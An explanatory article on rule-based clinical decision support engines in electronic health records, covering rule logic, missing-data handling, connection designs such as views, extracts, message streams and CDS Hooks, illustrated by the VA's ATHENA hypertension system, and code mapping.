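# Rule-based clinical advice engines in electronic health records: data connections, maintenance and patient safety

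## How a rule-based advice engine works inside a health record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its patients' diagnoses, test results, medicines and orders. Many EHRs include an advice engine, a program that applies explicit medical rules to a patient's data and shows the clinician a recommendation, such as starting a drug, repeating a test or not combining two medicines. Advice engines are one type of clinical decision support (CDS), which also includes reminders, ready-made order forms and reference pages.

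People write the rules. For Exandra, a diabetes engine that the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim built, medical experts worked through the Diabetes Canada guideline and wrote a treatment recommendation for every combination of patient characteristics the engine covers. A second expert then checked each step, according to *Analytical validation of Exandra*.

### The parts and the order in which they run

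An engine needs patient data, a knowledge base (the stored rules, drug lists, thresholds and messages) and a program that applies the knowledge base to the data. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) calls that program the inference engine and includes a further component, the screen or message that gives the clinician the result. Because the knowledge base is separate from the program, a hospital can change a threshold without rewriting the software.

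*A national clinical decision support infrastructure* describes the usual sequence. When an event triggers a rule, the engine retrieves the data the rule needs from the clinical system, works out its conclusions for that patient, and returns them through the same system, so the clinician does not have to open another program. In another arrangement, the clinical system sends the patient's data to the engine and gets conclusions back, and the people who run the record decide when to send the data and how to display the conclusions. In both arrangements, the engine uses only the data it receives.

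Most rules follow the pattern "ON event IF condition THEN action", as given in SNOMED International's *Rules*. In one of its examples, an emergency department doctor orders a blood potassium test for a patient with chest pain (the event). If the patient takes digoxin, a heart drug, and the result is below 3.0 millimoles per litre (the condition), the system pages the doctor (the action). Arden Syntax, a long-established language for writing medical rules, has separate slots for much the same elements.

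Each condition has a name and a value. The name, such as "drug prescribed", corresponds to a field in the record, and the program compares the value, such as digoxin, with the field's contents. If the field is empty or contains something unexpected, the comparison goes wrong even if the rule is medically sound.

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is a simplified illustration and not medical guidance.

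> ON the clinician opening the patient's chart
> IF hypertension is among the patient's diagnoses
> AND the latest blood pressure is above target
> AND no thiazide diuretic is on the medication list
> AND no contraindication, such as low potassium, is on record
> THEN suggest a thiazide diuretic

Hypertension is persistently high blood pressure. Thiazide diuretics are tablets that lower it by making the kidneys excrete more sodium and water. A contraindication is a reason not to give a drug. The illustration uses a blood pressure target below 130/80 millimetres of mercury. This target belongs in the knowledge base because a new guideline can change it. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) announced a guideline that replaced the 2017 edition. A real engine would also have to choose between thiazides and several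 other classes of drug, a step the illustration omits.

The two "no" conditions are there for safety. Thiazides make the body lose potassium, and low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, particularly in patients who take digoxin. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, publishes official prescribing information for bendroflumethiazide, a common thiazide. This *Summary of Product Characteristics* rules out the drug for patients with low potassium that resists treatment, severe kidney or liver failure, Addison's disease (a failure of the adrenal glands) or several other conditions. It defines low potassium as below 3.4 millimoles and requires that it be corrected. It also warns that adding a second thiazide raises the risk of low potassium.

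### The codes behind the words

A rule that mentions "hypertension" does not search for the word. It searches for codes, and a typical record uses several systems of them:

- ICD, the International Statistical Classification of Diseases, supplies standard codes for diagnoses, such as B18.1 for a form of chronic hepatitis B.
- LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) identifies tests and measurements, with 8480-6, for example, standing for systolic blood pressure, the upper of the two numbers in a reading.
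- SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts of nearly every kind, from diseases and procedures to a patient's family history.
- Local drug codes are the numbers that a hospital or pharmacy system gives to the products it stocks, and another hospital may use different numbers for the same tablet.

The same concept can appear under many codes, so a rule normally refers to a value set, which is a list of all the codes for that concept.

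The meaning of a code also depends on where it sits in the record. SNOMED International describes a rule that displays guidance on early chronic kidney disease whenever it finds the code for that condition. The rule fired for a patient whose code was in the past history section, where the guidance did not apply. In another example, a rule looks for the single code that means "family history of diabetes", but staff had entered the ordinary diabetes code in the record's family history section, so the rule found no match. By convention, a condition is assumed to be present, current and the patient's own unless the code or its place in the record indicates otherwise. A thiazide rule that ignored the section could therefore treat a mother's hypertension as the patient's.

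### What one wrong or missing fact does

Suppose a patient has diagnosed hypertension, a latest blood pressure reading of 152/94, no thiazide and a normal potassium of 4.1. The illustrative rule should fire, meaning its conditions are met and its advice appears. The table changes one thing at a time in this example.

| The patient | The engine's data | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Complete and correct | Suggests a thiazide | Advice as intended |
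| As described | Diagnosis of hypertension missing | Nothing | Missed treatment |
| As described | Reading entered as 125/74 | Nothing | Missed treatment |
| As described | Still list a thiazide stopped last year | Nothing | Missed treatment |
| Already takes a thiazide | Thiazide missing | Suggests a thiazide | Duplicate drug, risk of low potassium |
| Potassium is 2.9 | Potassium result missing | Suggests a thiazide | Drug that lowers potassium further |

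The pattern follows from the rule's logic. Write H for the diagnosis, B for blood pressure above target, T for a current thiazide and C for a contraindication. The rule fires when

H ∧ B ∧ ¬T ∧ ¬C

is true, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". H and B must be present. Deleting either can only turn advice into silence. T and C must be absent, so deleting either can only turn silence into advice. Anyone reviewing a rule can therefore predict the direction of failure, condition by condition, before looking at any data.

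A total loss of data is also harder to notice than a partial one. If no data arrive for a patient, H is missing and the rule produces nothing, exactly as it would for a healthy person, so the clinician sees no sign of an error. Wrong advice is the danger when a feed delivers diagnoses and blood pressures but drops the medicines or laboratory results. A clinician who knows the patient may catch that error because the advice appears on the screen.

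Missing facts of this sort can affect most of the patients a rule is for. Sutton and colleagues describe a tool that prompted clinicians to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, since these patients are prone to serious infections. The prompt depended on an entry in the problem list, the record's summary of a patient's conditions. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry, so the rule could not identify them. The remedy was a second tool that got clinicians to complete the problem list.

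### Why "not recorded" usually counts as "not true"

The last two rows of the table depend on a step that is not written in the rule. When the program finds no thiazide on the list, it treats the patient as taking none. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. As *A Formal Representation of the WHO and UNICEF Estimates* explains, databases store positive facts, and a program treats whatever it cannot find or derive as false. In the medical example in *Toward Sensor-Based Context Aware Systems*, a person whose name is not on the list of chronically ill patients counts as not chronically ill, regardless of how the list was compiled.

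The assumption is practical because clinicians record the diseases a patient has but rarely those the patient does not have. *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information* (Dameron, Besana and colleagues, 2013) points out that a condition such as "absence of ischemic heart disease" would probably never be met if a program had to find it in the record. Similarly, a thiazide rule that required a written statement that the patient does not have Addison's disease would almost never fire.

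So the assumption is reasonable when the list is nearly complete but risky otherwise. A hospital's record of the drugs it dispensed this week is probably a fair basis for concluding "no thiazide". A clinic's medication list is a much weaker basis if the patient also sees two specialists elsewhere.

### "Unknown" as a third value

In some rule languages, a condition can be unknown as well as true or false. One example is *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* from Health Level Seven (HL7), the organisation that publishes the main standards for exchanging health data. The language uses a special value, null, for missing information, and a comparison with a missing value gives null. For example, the condition "the latest potassium is below 3.4" is null if there is no potassium result.

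Unknown values then combine by fixed rules, which show whether a missing result matters for a particular patient. When "and" joins two conditions, HL7 specifies that the result is false if either is false, true if both are true, and null (unknown) otherwise. The negation of an unknown is also unknown. Suppose a patient has hypertension and a high blood pressure reading, is not taking a thiazide, and has no potassium result. The whole condition is unknown, whereas the closed-world version would have made it true. If the blood pressure is on target, the condition is false whatever the potassium level, and nobody needs to follow up the missing test.

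In practice, this protection depends on how the author phrases the condition. In HL7's language, a request for data always returns a list, which is empty if nothing is found. "There is no potassium result below 3.4" is true of an empty list, so a rule written that way still fires. "The latest potassium is not below 3.4" evaluates to unknown, so the rule does not fire. Two authors could write the same medical rule in these two ways and get opposite behaviour. The medication list has a worse form of the same problem, because an absent drug leaves no blank field to mark the gap. Unless the source system also reports whether anyone has reviewed the list, the engine cannot distinguish "takes no thiazide" from "nobody entered the thiazide".

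The other limit is that "unknown" needs its own output. A program that acts only on "true" will produce nothing when the potassium value is missing. That is probably safer than giving wrong advice, but a message to check the potassium before considering a thiazide is more useful.

Data that Dameron and colleagues collected on a related task, matching patients to clinical trials, show the benefits and drawbacks of treating "unknown" as a separate outcome. They examined 286 prostate cancer cases (252 patients) that specialists at a hospital in Rennes had discussed in weekly meetings. About three in five values were unspecified on the 65-field case forms. Under the closed-world reading, every patient failed all four trials because something was missing, although 62 of them were eligible for at least one. With "unknown" as a separate outcome, the program sorted the cases for the first trial into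 137 definite rejections and 149 possibles. The possibles included all 30 patients whom the specialists had chosen.

But 119 other patients were also listed as possibly eligible, and no patient was classed as definitely eligible. A stricter requirement on tumour grade cut the possible matches to 67 but excluded six of the 30 correct patients. Specialists in a planning meeting can work through a list in which four out of five names are false leads, but a clinician with a patient in the room will not tolerate pop-ups that are wrong that often. It makes sense for an advice engine to reserve "unknown" for the few facts, such as potassium, whose absence could do harm and which someone can readily check. A full list of rare contraindications would be unsuitable because each of them is unknown in nearly every patient.

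### Engines with written rules and models that learn

Other decision support programs have no hand-written rules and instead use a statistical or machine-learning model that derives patterns from past patients' data. Sutton and colleagues note that people struggle to understand the logic behind such a model's recommendations and that suitable data are often hard to get. With written rules, a reviewer can trace any piece of advice to one rule and a handful of facts, and an error must lie in the rule, the facts or the program. The table above is possible only because advice can be traced in this way. No comparable table exists for a learned model, because the effect of a missing potassium result depends on patterns that nobody wrote down.

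The boundary is not sharp. Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, reviewed 28 studies of medical rule engines and found that some of the later ones combined rules with machine learning or with software that extracts facts from free text. In such a system, the rule is still readable, but one of the facts it uses may be an uncertain prediction from a model.

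### From separate programs to built-in engines

The first medical advice programs date from the 1970s. *Harnessing the power of clinical decision support systems* names MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antibiotics, and INTERNIST-1, which aimed to help them diagnose complex cases. Both relied mainly on if-then rules that encoded experts' knowledge. Early programs generally stood alone, so the user had to type in every finding. That took time, but a doctor who has to enter a potassium result notices when there is none. HELP, a hospital alert system, was an early exception because it drew on data that the hospital's computers already held. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* counts HELP among the pioneers.

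Integrating advice engines with electronic records became a priority as the records spread in the 1990s and 2000s. ATHENA, an advice system for hypertension, dates from this period. An engine inside the record can issue alerts without being asked and saves clinicians from typing in patient data, but *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients* notes that it depends on one vendor's record system and is hard to move to another. Two later designs are meant to reduce this dependence. One uses a standard format for the medical knowledge so that different systems can run it, and the other keeps the engine separate and connects it to the record through a standard interface.

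In the United States, government payments encouraged hospitals to add decision support to their records. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that 41% of US hospitals with an electronic record also had decision support in 2013. They also report that 40.2% of all US hospitals had advanced decision support capability in 2017. These figures do not show a trend because they measure different things.

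In the review by Alnattah and colleagues, studies from before 2015 mostly used ordinary database queries or workflow software, those from 2015 to 2020 used dedicated rule software such as Drools, and one after 2020 used the engine built into Epic, a widely used commercial record. The numbers are small, and the review left out decision support studies that did not use a "rule engine", so it probably understates how common built-in engines are.

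Standalone programs still exist. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* describes a 2026 system for managing the blood thinner warfarin. Its developers built it without a link to any health record, partly because the clinics it was meant for had such varied computer systems.

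## Choosing how the engine reads the record

An advice engine that uses facts from a health record must connect to the source system, meaning the record, laboratory or pharmacy software that holds them. In the five common arrangements, the rules run inside the record's own software, or the engine reads the live tables through a read-only view, works from a scheduled copy in a separate database, receives a stream of messages, or responds to a request from the record software while the clinician works. The choice determines how old the facts can be and which facts can be missing.

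The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, has tried some version of nearly all five. Its record has two main parts. VistA stores the data, and clinicians use the Computerized Patient Record System (CPRS) to read charts and enter orders.

### Rules inside the record's own software

A built-in rule needs no outside connection. For instance, CPRS checks orders for metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear, against the patient's kidney function results. VA's *Computerized Patient Record System (CPRS) Technical Manual* (2025) lists this check among the October 2024 additions. A CPRS reminder prompts staff to act on blood pressure readings of 140/90 or higher, and VA has extended it so that staff can also order kidney tests from it.

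Rules built with the record vendor's own tool can usually read whatever the record holds at that moment, including an order that the clinician has not yet signed. They run on the same machines that serve the clinicians, so a slow rule delays everyone who places an order. When the vendor reorganises the tables, it normally adapts the rule software too, but the hospital still has to check any rules it wrote itself. Few parties need to agree, mainly the team that runs the record and the clinicians responsible for the advice. The rules can do only what the vendor's tool allows, and they are hard to move to another vendor's record.

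Simple built-in advice can work well. Halsey (2025) describes a blood pressure advisory in the record of Stanford Medicine's primary care network. The advisory alerted medical assistants first and then clinicians. The likelihood that a patient's hypertension was under control rose by an average of 18.3% a month, and new diagnoses rose from 12.1% to 20.6%. The alerts came with new team routines, so the figures do not isolate the software's effect.

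### A read-only view of the live tables

A read-only view lets the engine query the source system's data but not change them. In most databases, it is a named, stored query. An administrator chooses the columns and patients once, and the engine then queries the view as if it were a table. The data are current as of the last saved entry.

Every query adds to the load on the live system. Looking up one patient's latest potassium adds little, but finding which of 10,000 patients have uncontrolled blood pressure could slow the clinic down. Rajeevan, Niehoff and colleagues (2017) explain in *Utilizing patient data from the veterans administration electronic health record* that VistA's storage suits fetching one patient's data quickly, while searches across many patients belong in VA's separate data warehouse.

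Live data are also raw. Rajeevan and colleagues built Neuropath/CDS, a pilot tool for treating nerve pain, which needed each patient's current daily dose. They read VistA through its web services, which return one type of data for one patient on request, so the engine doesn't have to handle the file layout. By 2016 so many outside programs wanted access that VA defined a new set of such services, according to VA's *VistA Integration Adapter 1.0 User Guide* (2016). In the data Neuropath/CDS read, the dose field was usually blank, and the dose was recorded in free text elsewhere. One entry had the words "TWICE DAILY" in the middle of the drug name metoprolol tartrate. An aspirin entry gave 81 milligrams in the name field and 162 in the schedule field, presumably because the patient was to take two tablets.

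Current medicines came from two VistA tables, one for VA prescriptions and one for prescriptions from elsewhere. An engine that read only the first would miss every drug prescribed by an outside doctor.

A renamed column usually makes a view fail with an error, which somebody notices. It is worse if the vendor starts storing new prescriptions in a second table and leaves the old one in place, because the view still runs but returns fewer current drugs each week. If the source system's owner maintains the view, they can rewrite it after an upgrade so that the engine receives the same columns as before. The access agreement should name who does this. The agreement normally involves the database owner, the security staff and often the vendor, whose contract may restrict direct access to the tables.

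### Why read-only access does not protect the patient

Read-only access appeals to the people who run a record because it prevents the engine from deleting results, overwriting doses or corrupting tables. The engine can still slow the system with heavy queries or leak the data it has read. It can also harm patients, because clinicians act on its advice.

Suppose the view omits laboratory results, so the engine suggests a thiazide for a patient with low potassium, and the doctor orders it. The order enters the record from the doctor's account with the doctor's permissions, so no security control has failed.

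In *Post-fielding Surveillance of a Guideline-based Decision Support System*, Chan, Martins and colleagues list ways a drug-advice system can introduce errors, starting with missing data that lead it to recommend a contraindicated drug. They also cite an experiment with software that interprets electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software gave a wrong interpretation, 67.7% of physicians agreed with it, compared with 33.1% when they had no computer interpretation, which shows that software can change physicians' conclusions without writing to the record.

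A hospital has to check whether a read-only engine's advice could harm patients, as well as whether the program could harm the data. The security team's approval covers only the risk to the data.

### A scheduled extract into a separate database

A scheduled extract is a copy of selected data that a program makes at fixed times, often nightly, and loads into a separate database. VA's data warehouse is a very large extract, refreshed every night, in which VistA systems around the country update four regional warehouses and these update a national one. Rajeevan and colleagues copied selected data from their regional warehouse into a local database once a week so that their tools could respond quickly. Just before each weekly copy, the local data could be about eight days behind VistA. That delay is probably acceptable for a diagnosis of diabetes but not for a potassium result from that morning.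 Neuropath/CDS therefore took diagnoses and past prescriptions from the weekly copy and current medicines live from VistA.

The delay allows time to clean the data. Before loading the diagnoses, the team's program reduced them to a yes-or-no flag for each of five diseases. The flags made retrieval fast, but the program discarded the original codes, so anyone who later found a code missing from the list would have to go back to the data warehouse.

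The same group's TRIM tool checked older patients' prescriptions for drugs likely to do more harm than good, and it needed only the name and class of each drug. The team used live VistA data because it was familiar, but later concluded that the warehouse's cleaned drug names would have been much simpler to use. The warehouse was little help with doses because its standardised schedule field was empty for most prescriptions.

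An extract puts one heavy load on the source system, usually at a quiet hour. If the tables change and the extract program fails, the separate database still holds yesterday's copy. Unless someone has built in a check, the engine then keeps producing normal-looking advice from out-of-date patient data.

The extract is a second store of identifiable patient data, so both privacy staff and the database's owners must approve it. In VA there can be many owners, because VistA's files are kept at the individual facilities, and VA tells data users that each facility has to grant access to its own files.

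### A stream of messages

The source system can send a short structured message whenever something happens, such as a new laboratory result, an admission or a prescription, without waiting for a query. Many hospital systems already exchange data this way, in an older HL7 format. *Elevating clinical care quality and patient safety*, from the software company DSS, describes the company's program that sends data from VistA to commercial applications when such events occur and can also carry data back.

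Messages normally arrive within seconds or minutes and put little load on the source system. An engine that receives them can act on a dangerous result even when nobody has the chart open, for instance by paging the doctor, as in the earlier digoxin rule.

But each message describes only one event, so the engine has to build its own list of the patient's current drugs by loading the older history once and then applying every start, change and stop. If a "stop" message gets lost, the list stays wrong until someone compares it with the record.

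The message format usually stays the same when the tables are reorganised, provided the vendor updates the program that fills in the messages. If the vendor misses a field, the engine may receive a valid message with a blank in it. Somebody has to watch for blank fields and for messages stuck in a queue. VA's *VistA Health Level Seven (HL7) Event Monitoring* (2004) documents a software update for this kind of monitoring. The staff who run the hospital's interfaces and the suppliers at both ends have to agree to the connection.

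### A call to an outside service

The last arrangement reverses the direction, so that the record software calls the engine. It generally relies on two HL7 standards. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the common format for exchanging health data between programs, and it divides a record into units called resources, such as a condition, a medication request or an observation. CDS Hooks defines how record software calls a decision support service at set points in a clinician's work. A call runs as follows:

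1. The clinician reaches a trigger point, called a hook. Opening a chart is one hook and signing an order is another.
2. The record software sends a request to the engine's web address. The request identifies the hook, the patient and the user, and for an order it includes the draft.
3. The record software supplies further facts with the request, or gives the engine a temporary pass to query the record's FHIR server for them.
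4. The engine applies its rules and returns "cards", which are short pieces of advice with a level of urgency. A card can contain a suggested order.
5. The record software displays the cards. If the clinician accepts a suggested order, the record software makes the change, so the engine itself never writes to the record.

A hook has the advantage of passing the draft order to the engine. That order may not be in any table yet, so a view or an extract could not supply it. Each call adds little load, but a hook on chart opening triggers a call every time anyone opens a chart.

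The difficulty is speed, because the clinician is waiting. The standard's target is an answer in roughly half a second. If the engine is slow or the network is down, the record software will usually carry on without advice, and the clinician may not notice. Advice can also be missing without the clinician noticing if the temporary pass does not cover laboratory results. The vendor, the engine's operator and the hospital's security and privacy staff all have to agree, because each call may send patient data outside the hospital.

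Rajeevan and colleagues used a simpler form of the same idea for two of their tools. The clinician picked the tool from a CPRS menu. CPRS then opened a web page and passed along the patient's identifier, and the tool fetched the data from VistA. With a hook, the clinician doesn't have to remember that the tool exists.

### What commercial records let outside engines read

In the United States, certification rules under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 require vendors of certified record software to offer a FHIR interface for reading a standard set of data. The set includes diagnoses, medicines, allergies, laboratory results and vital signs, so in principle it covers every condition in the example thiazide rule. This requirement is a minimum and concerns queries, so software that meets it does not necessarily call an outside engine when a doctor signs an order.

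A standard interface also draws its data from the vendor's own database. The commercial vendor athenahealth, which is unrelated to VA's ATHENA system, publishes some of the details in its *Implementation Guide* (2022). For images and other media, the company fills the FHIR fields from a database view. An engine that reads such an interface is in effect using a read-only view that the vendor maintains. The "last updated" time records when the database entry changed, which may be well after the clinical event.

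VA has published a map that matches VistA's fields, such as the date of an adverse drug reaction, to FHIR fields. But several interfaces deliver VistA's data, and the *US Veterans Health Administration FHIR Map Set Implementation Guide* advises implementers to ask each interface's owner how that interface exposes the data.

What an outside engine can read from a commercial record at a given hospital in 2026 depends partly on the software version, the contract and the permissions the hospital grants, so the legal minimum and a 2022 guide to one product are not enough to establish it. The builder needs written answers from the vendor on which resources and hooks are available, whether the interface reads live tables or a copy, whether it includes medicines from outside prescribers, how many queries it allows, and how much notice the vendor gives of changes.

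### How ATHENA connects to VistA

ATHENA, the hypertension system that VA and Stanford researchers developed around 2000, combines two of these approaches. Its data come from a nightly extract, while a live signal from CPRS determines when its advice appears.

Goldstein (2006) describes the parts of ATHENA in *Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension with ATHENA DSS*. Each night a program extracts patient data from VistA. A data converter reshapes them for a patient database that uses SQL, the standard query language for tables. The guideline interpreter, ATHENA's inference engine, then applies the hypertension knowledge base and stores the advice. For questions about time, the interpreter uses a component that Tu, in *Using Protégé for Modeling Clinical Practice Guidelines*, calls a temporal data mediator. The mediator converts dated entries into periods, so a series of high readings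 could become "uncontrolled since March".

During clinic hours, an event monitor picks up the signals CPRS broadcasts as clinicians use it. When a clinician opens an eligible patient's record on the day of a scheduled primary care visit, the advice appears in a pop-up over the CPRS screen, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Guidelines for Drug Therapy of Hypertension*.

The team computed the advice overnight so that it would display quickly in clinic, but this meant it reflected the data available the night before. The design could handle real use. In a 15-month trial at nine sites, Chan and colleagues recorded advice for 19,859 visits by 10,806 patients.

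The trigger proved more fragile than the overnight computation. It depended on Windows messages from CPRS, which VA's computing department planned to replace with a "context vault", a shared store of details such as which patient's chart is open. Goldstein's team built a version for the vault, but went back to Windows messages after finding that the vault held no information about the user and was implemented inconsistently. In a later project, the team had to write new code when one medical centre moved to thin-client computers, on which programs run on a central server instead of the desktop. Either change could have stopped the pop-ups, even though the medical rules and data tables stayed the same.

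According to Goldstein, ATHENA needed cooperation from primary care clinicians, the computing department, the staff who support CPRS in the clinics, and managers. High-level support was important but not enough, because ATHENA was not among the computing department's priorities. Goldstein recommends recruiting a VA employee who understands VistA's file structures and can talk to both the department and the outside programmers.

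### The database mediator and its two levels of mapping

VistA stores its data in MUMPS, a system from the 1960s that arranges data in branching files instead of tables. ATHENA's designers put a database mediator called Athenaeum between those files and the engine. A mediator takes a query written in the engine's terms, finds the data in the source and returns them in the form the engine uses. According to *Implementing clinical practice guidelines while taking account of changing evidence*, ATHENA and its mediator have physical and logical data independence from VA's record, which should allow the engine to work with other record systems.

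Physical data independence means a program keeps working when the storage changes, for example when the data move to a different file format or an index is added. Logical data independence means it keeps working when the organisation of the data changes, for example when one prescription table becomes two. Database designers aim for both by describing the data at three levels. In Teradata's *SPARC Three Schema Architecture*, the internal level describes the storage, the external level consists of the views that programs use, and the conceptual level links the two. One mapping connects the conceptual level to the internal level, and another connects it to the external level.

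ATHENA's designers also found that their mediator needed two levels of mapping. In a simplified example based on the thiazide rule, a lower mapping could specify where VistA keeps a prescription's status and copy that status into a table. An upper mapping could then specify which entries in the table count as the engine's "current thiazide". If VA changed its storage, programmers would edit only the lower mapping. If VA split the prescriptions into two groups, they could handle the change in the upper one. With a single mapping, either change would mean reworking and retesting the whole translation.

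The designers concluded that the mediator also needed a knowledge-based component, probably because some of the translation requires medical knowledge and can't be done by renaming columns. For example, the mediator has to classify hydrochlorothiazide as a thiazide and determine whether a prescription that ran out last week still counts as current. If that knowledge is in an editable store, a clinician can review it without reading program code.

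Neither kind of independence helps when a field stays in place but staff or software use it differently. For example, Chan and colleagues traced missing prescriptions in ATHENA to the way VistA updated their status. VA facilities can also modify VistA locally, so a mapping that is correct at one hospital may be wrong at another. When the team later installed ATHENA at five medical centres, it validated the data extraction with local staff at each one.

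The idea of a shared solution is older than ATHENA. In *Bridging the Representational Heterogeneity of Clinical Databases* (1994), Sujansky and Altman proposed a standard abstract description of clinical data, with software to translate each query into the form a particular hospital's database needed. Current standards serve the same purpose. *Tracing the Progression of Sepsis in Critically Ill Children* describes an engine that uses openEHR, a standard with internationally agreed definitions of clinical data. Its queries work on any openEHR platform that uses those definitions, however the platform stores its data. Somebody at each hospital still has to map the local data to the definitions, but that work is done outside the engine.

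### Writing a blood pressure back to the record

Hypertension advice based on the previous night's data usually lacks the patient's latest blood pressure, because staff measure it at the visit. For the five-centre project, the team wrote code to fetch same-day readings that clinic staff had entered in the record, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *VISN Collaborative for Improving Hypertension Management With ATHENA-HTN*.

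The remaining problem was readings that clinicians took themselves. A doctor who saw a blood pressure of 152/94 might let the patient rest and measure again. The doctor could type the new value into ATHENA to get updated recommendations, but would then have to enter it again in the patient's VistA record. The team therefore added an option to write the reading from ATHENA to VistA.

The stated purpose was to avoid double entry, but the option probably also improves safety. Without it, if a busy doctor skips the second entry, the record and the next night's extract keep only the older, higher reading. However, the connection is no longer read-only, so a reading that is mistyped or entered for the wrong patient now goes into the record, where other clinicians and programs will rely on it. The option limits this risk because it covers only one kind of measurement, which the clinician has just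 taken and chooses to send.

Even a built-in tool may be unable to save a value where other rules would read it. Staff can document a patient-reported blood pressure in VA's hypertension reminder, but VA notes that the reading stays in the visit note and cannot go into the vital signs file. An engine that reads only the vital signs file will not find it.

### Decision table

A builder can start with the item of data that would do the most harm if it were late or missing. For the thiazide rule, this is probably the potassium result or the medication list. A nightly extract alone is too slow for these if a doctor might prescribe within hours of a new result. Diagnoses change slowly, so they can come from an extract even when the other data come from a live source. The ages in the table apply only when the connection is working.

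| Connection | What the engine can read | Age of data | Load on source system | When tables change | Who must agree | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | Most of the record, including draft orders | Seconds | Rules run on the live system | Vendor adapts the rule software; hospital checks its own rules | Record team, clinical leads | Simple rules about current orders and results |
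| Read-only view | Selected live columns | Seconds | Every query runs on the live system | View fails, or loses rows without an error | Database owner, security staff, often the vendor | Fresh facts about one patient at a time |
| Scheduled extract | Selected data, including long histories | Up to about a day if nightly | One heavy read, usually at night | Extract fails and the old copy stays in use | Database owner, privacy staff, each site | Slow-moving facts and advice computed in advance |
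| Message stream | Events since the connection began, plus any initial load | Seconds to minutes | Low | Format usually survives, but fields can go blank | Interface staff, suppliers at both ends | Urgent results when nobody has the chart open |
| CDS Hooks call | The draft order and whatever FHIR data the record exposes | Seconds, or the age of the copy behind the FHIR server | Small per call, but many calls | Vendor must update the FHIR mapping | Vendor, engine's operator, security and privacy staff | Advice at the moment of ordering, across different records |

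## Translating local codes into the terms the rules use

A working connection delivers the source system's own codes, units and field names. A table or program called a mapping converts them into the terms the rules use. If the mapping is wrong, the engine can give wrong advice even when the data it receives are complete and current.

### Mapping a rule step by step

The work starts with a list of the facts the rule needs. The thiazide rule has four conditions but needs more than four facts, because "no contraindication" covers several diseases as well as low potassium. Delvaux, Vaes and colleagues (2020), in *Coding Systems for Clinical Decision Support*, found 21 clinical concepts in three recommendations on preventive care. A clinician needs to define each item on the list. Otherwise a programmer will end up making medical decisions, such as whether "hypertension" includes high blood pressure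 that occurs only in pregnancy, or whether "latest blood pressure" includes readings the patient took at home.

The team then finds where the record stores each fact by reading charts and talking to the staff who enter the data. A diagnosis may be in the problem list, among the codes the hospital assigned at discharge, or only in the text of a letter. As the VA examples showed, prescriptions can be in two tables, and a blood pressure can be in a visit note that the rules don't use.

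The value set for hypertension has to leave out pulmonary and portal hypertension. These are high pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs and the liver, and neither is a reason to prescribe a thiazide. The coding system affects how hard it is to choose the codes. ICD-10 codes form a hierarchy, so an engine can select a whole branch by its first characters. Delvaux and colleagues give the example of K29, which selects ten kinds of stomach and duodenal inflammation. SNOMED CT's code numbers do not reflect how concepts are related, so the engine must either follow the relationships stored in SNOMED CT or hold a list of every code. For the two drug concepts in the three recommendations, those lists contained 53 and 163 codes.

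Drug classifications also have gaps. ATC, an international scheme that groups drugs by the organ they act on and by their chemistry, has a branch for plain thiazides. But many patients take a thiazide in a combination tablet with another blood pressure drug, and ATC places many of these tablets in other branches. An engine that checked only the plain branch would miss the thiazide in those tablets and suggest a second one. Delvaux and colleagues found that no single coding system covered every concept they needed.

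A terminology server can do some of the routine work. *Ontoserver* (Metke-Jimenez, Steel and colleagues, 2018) describes an Australian server that follows the FHIR standard. Its "expand" operation lists every code in a value set, "validate-code" checks whether a given code belongs to the set, and "translate" finds the matching code in another coding system. The server can also fetch new releases of the coding systems. Someone still has to decide which codes belong in a value set, such as whether to include a pregnancy diagnosis in the hypertension set.

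After the codes are translated, the units must also match those in the rules. Potassium is easy because its value is the same in millimoles and milliequivalents, the two units laboratories commonly use. Creatinine, a waste product measured to judge kidney function, is harder because its value changes with the unit. A result of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre equals about 309 micromoles per litre and points to severe kidney failure. If the rule's threshold is in micromoles per litre and the engine receives 3.5 without a unit, the result falls far below the threshold and the engine misses the contraindication. It is safer for the engine to reject a number that arrives without a unit.

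The mapping must also specify which status values count. A prescription may be active, suspended, stopped or expired, and a laboratory result may be preliminary, final, corrected or cancelled. For the thiazide rule, an active prescription clearly counts, but a clinician has to decide whether one suspended last week does.

A clinician and an analyst then check the mapping against real charts. The clinician reads a sample of charts without seeing the engine's classifications and notes whether each patient has hypertension, takes a thiazide and so on. The analyst compares these notes with the mapping's results and traces each difference to a code, field or status. The sample has to include patients the mapping left out, because reviewing only the patients it included won't reveal a missing code. Another easy check is to count how often the clinics used each blood pressure code in the past year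 and look for common codes missing from the value set.

Two people mapping codes separately catch more errors than one person does. *Interoperable, Domain-Specific Extensions for the German Corona Consensus (GECCO)* reports that two information specialists independently mapped every item in a German Covid-19 research dataset and settled their differences with medical experts. In Delvaux and colleagues' study, one person built the code sets for the three recommendations, and the team lists the lack of a second reviewer as a limitation.

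The last step is to record the value set's owner and version, the release of each coding system it uses, the rules that depend on it, and the reasons for any doubtful choice. Somebody has to be responsible when a new drug arrives or the source system changes a code that had been mapped correctly.

For the thiazide rule, the finished work might look like this. The entries are an illustration and would need checking at each hospital.

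| Fact | Where to look | Include | Leave out | Unit and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Problem list, discharge diagnoses | ICD-10 codes I10 to I15, subject to the clinician's review | Pulmonary and portal hypertension, family history | Active diagnosis |
| Latest blood pressure | Vital signs file | Every code the clinics use for systolic and diastolic readings | Target values | Millimetres of mercury, both numbers from one reading |
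| Current thiazide | Prescriptions from this clinic and from elsewhere | Plain thiazides and combination tablets | Forms that do not reach the whole body, if any appear | Active prescription |
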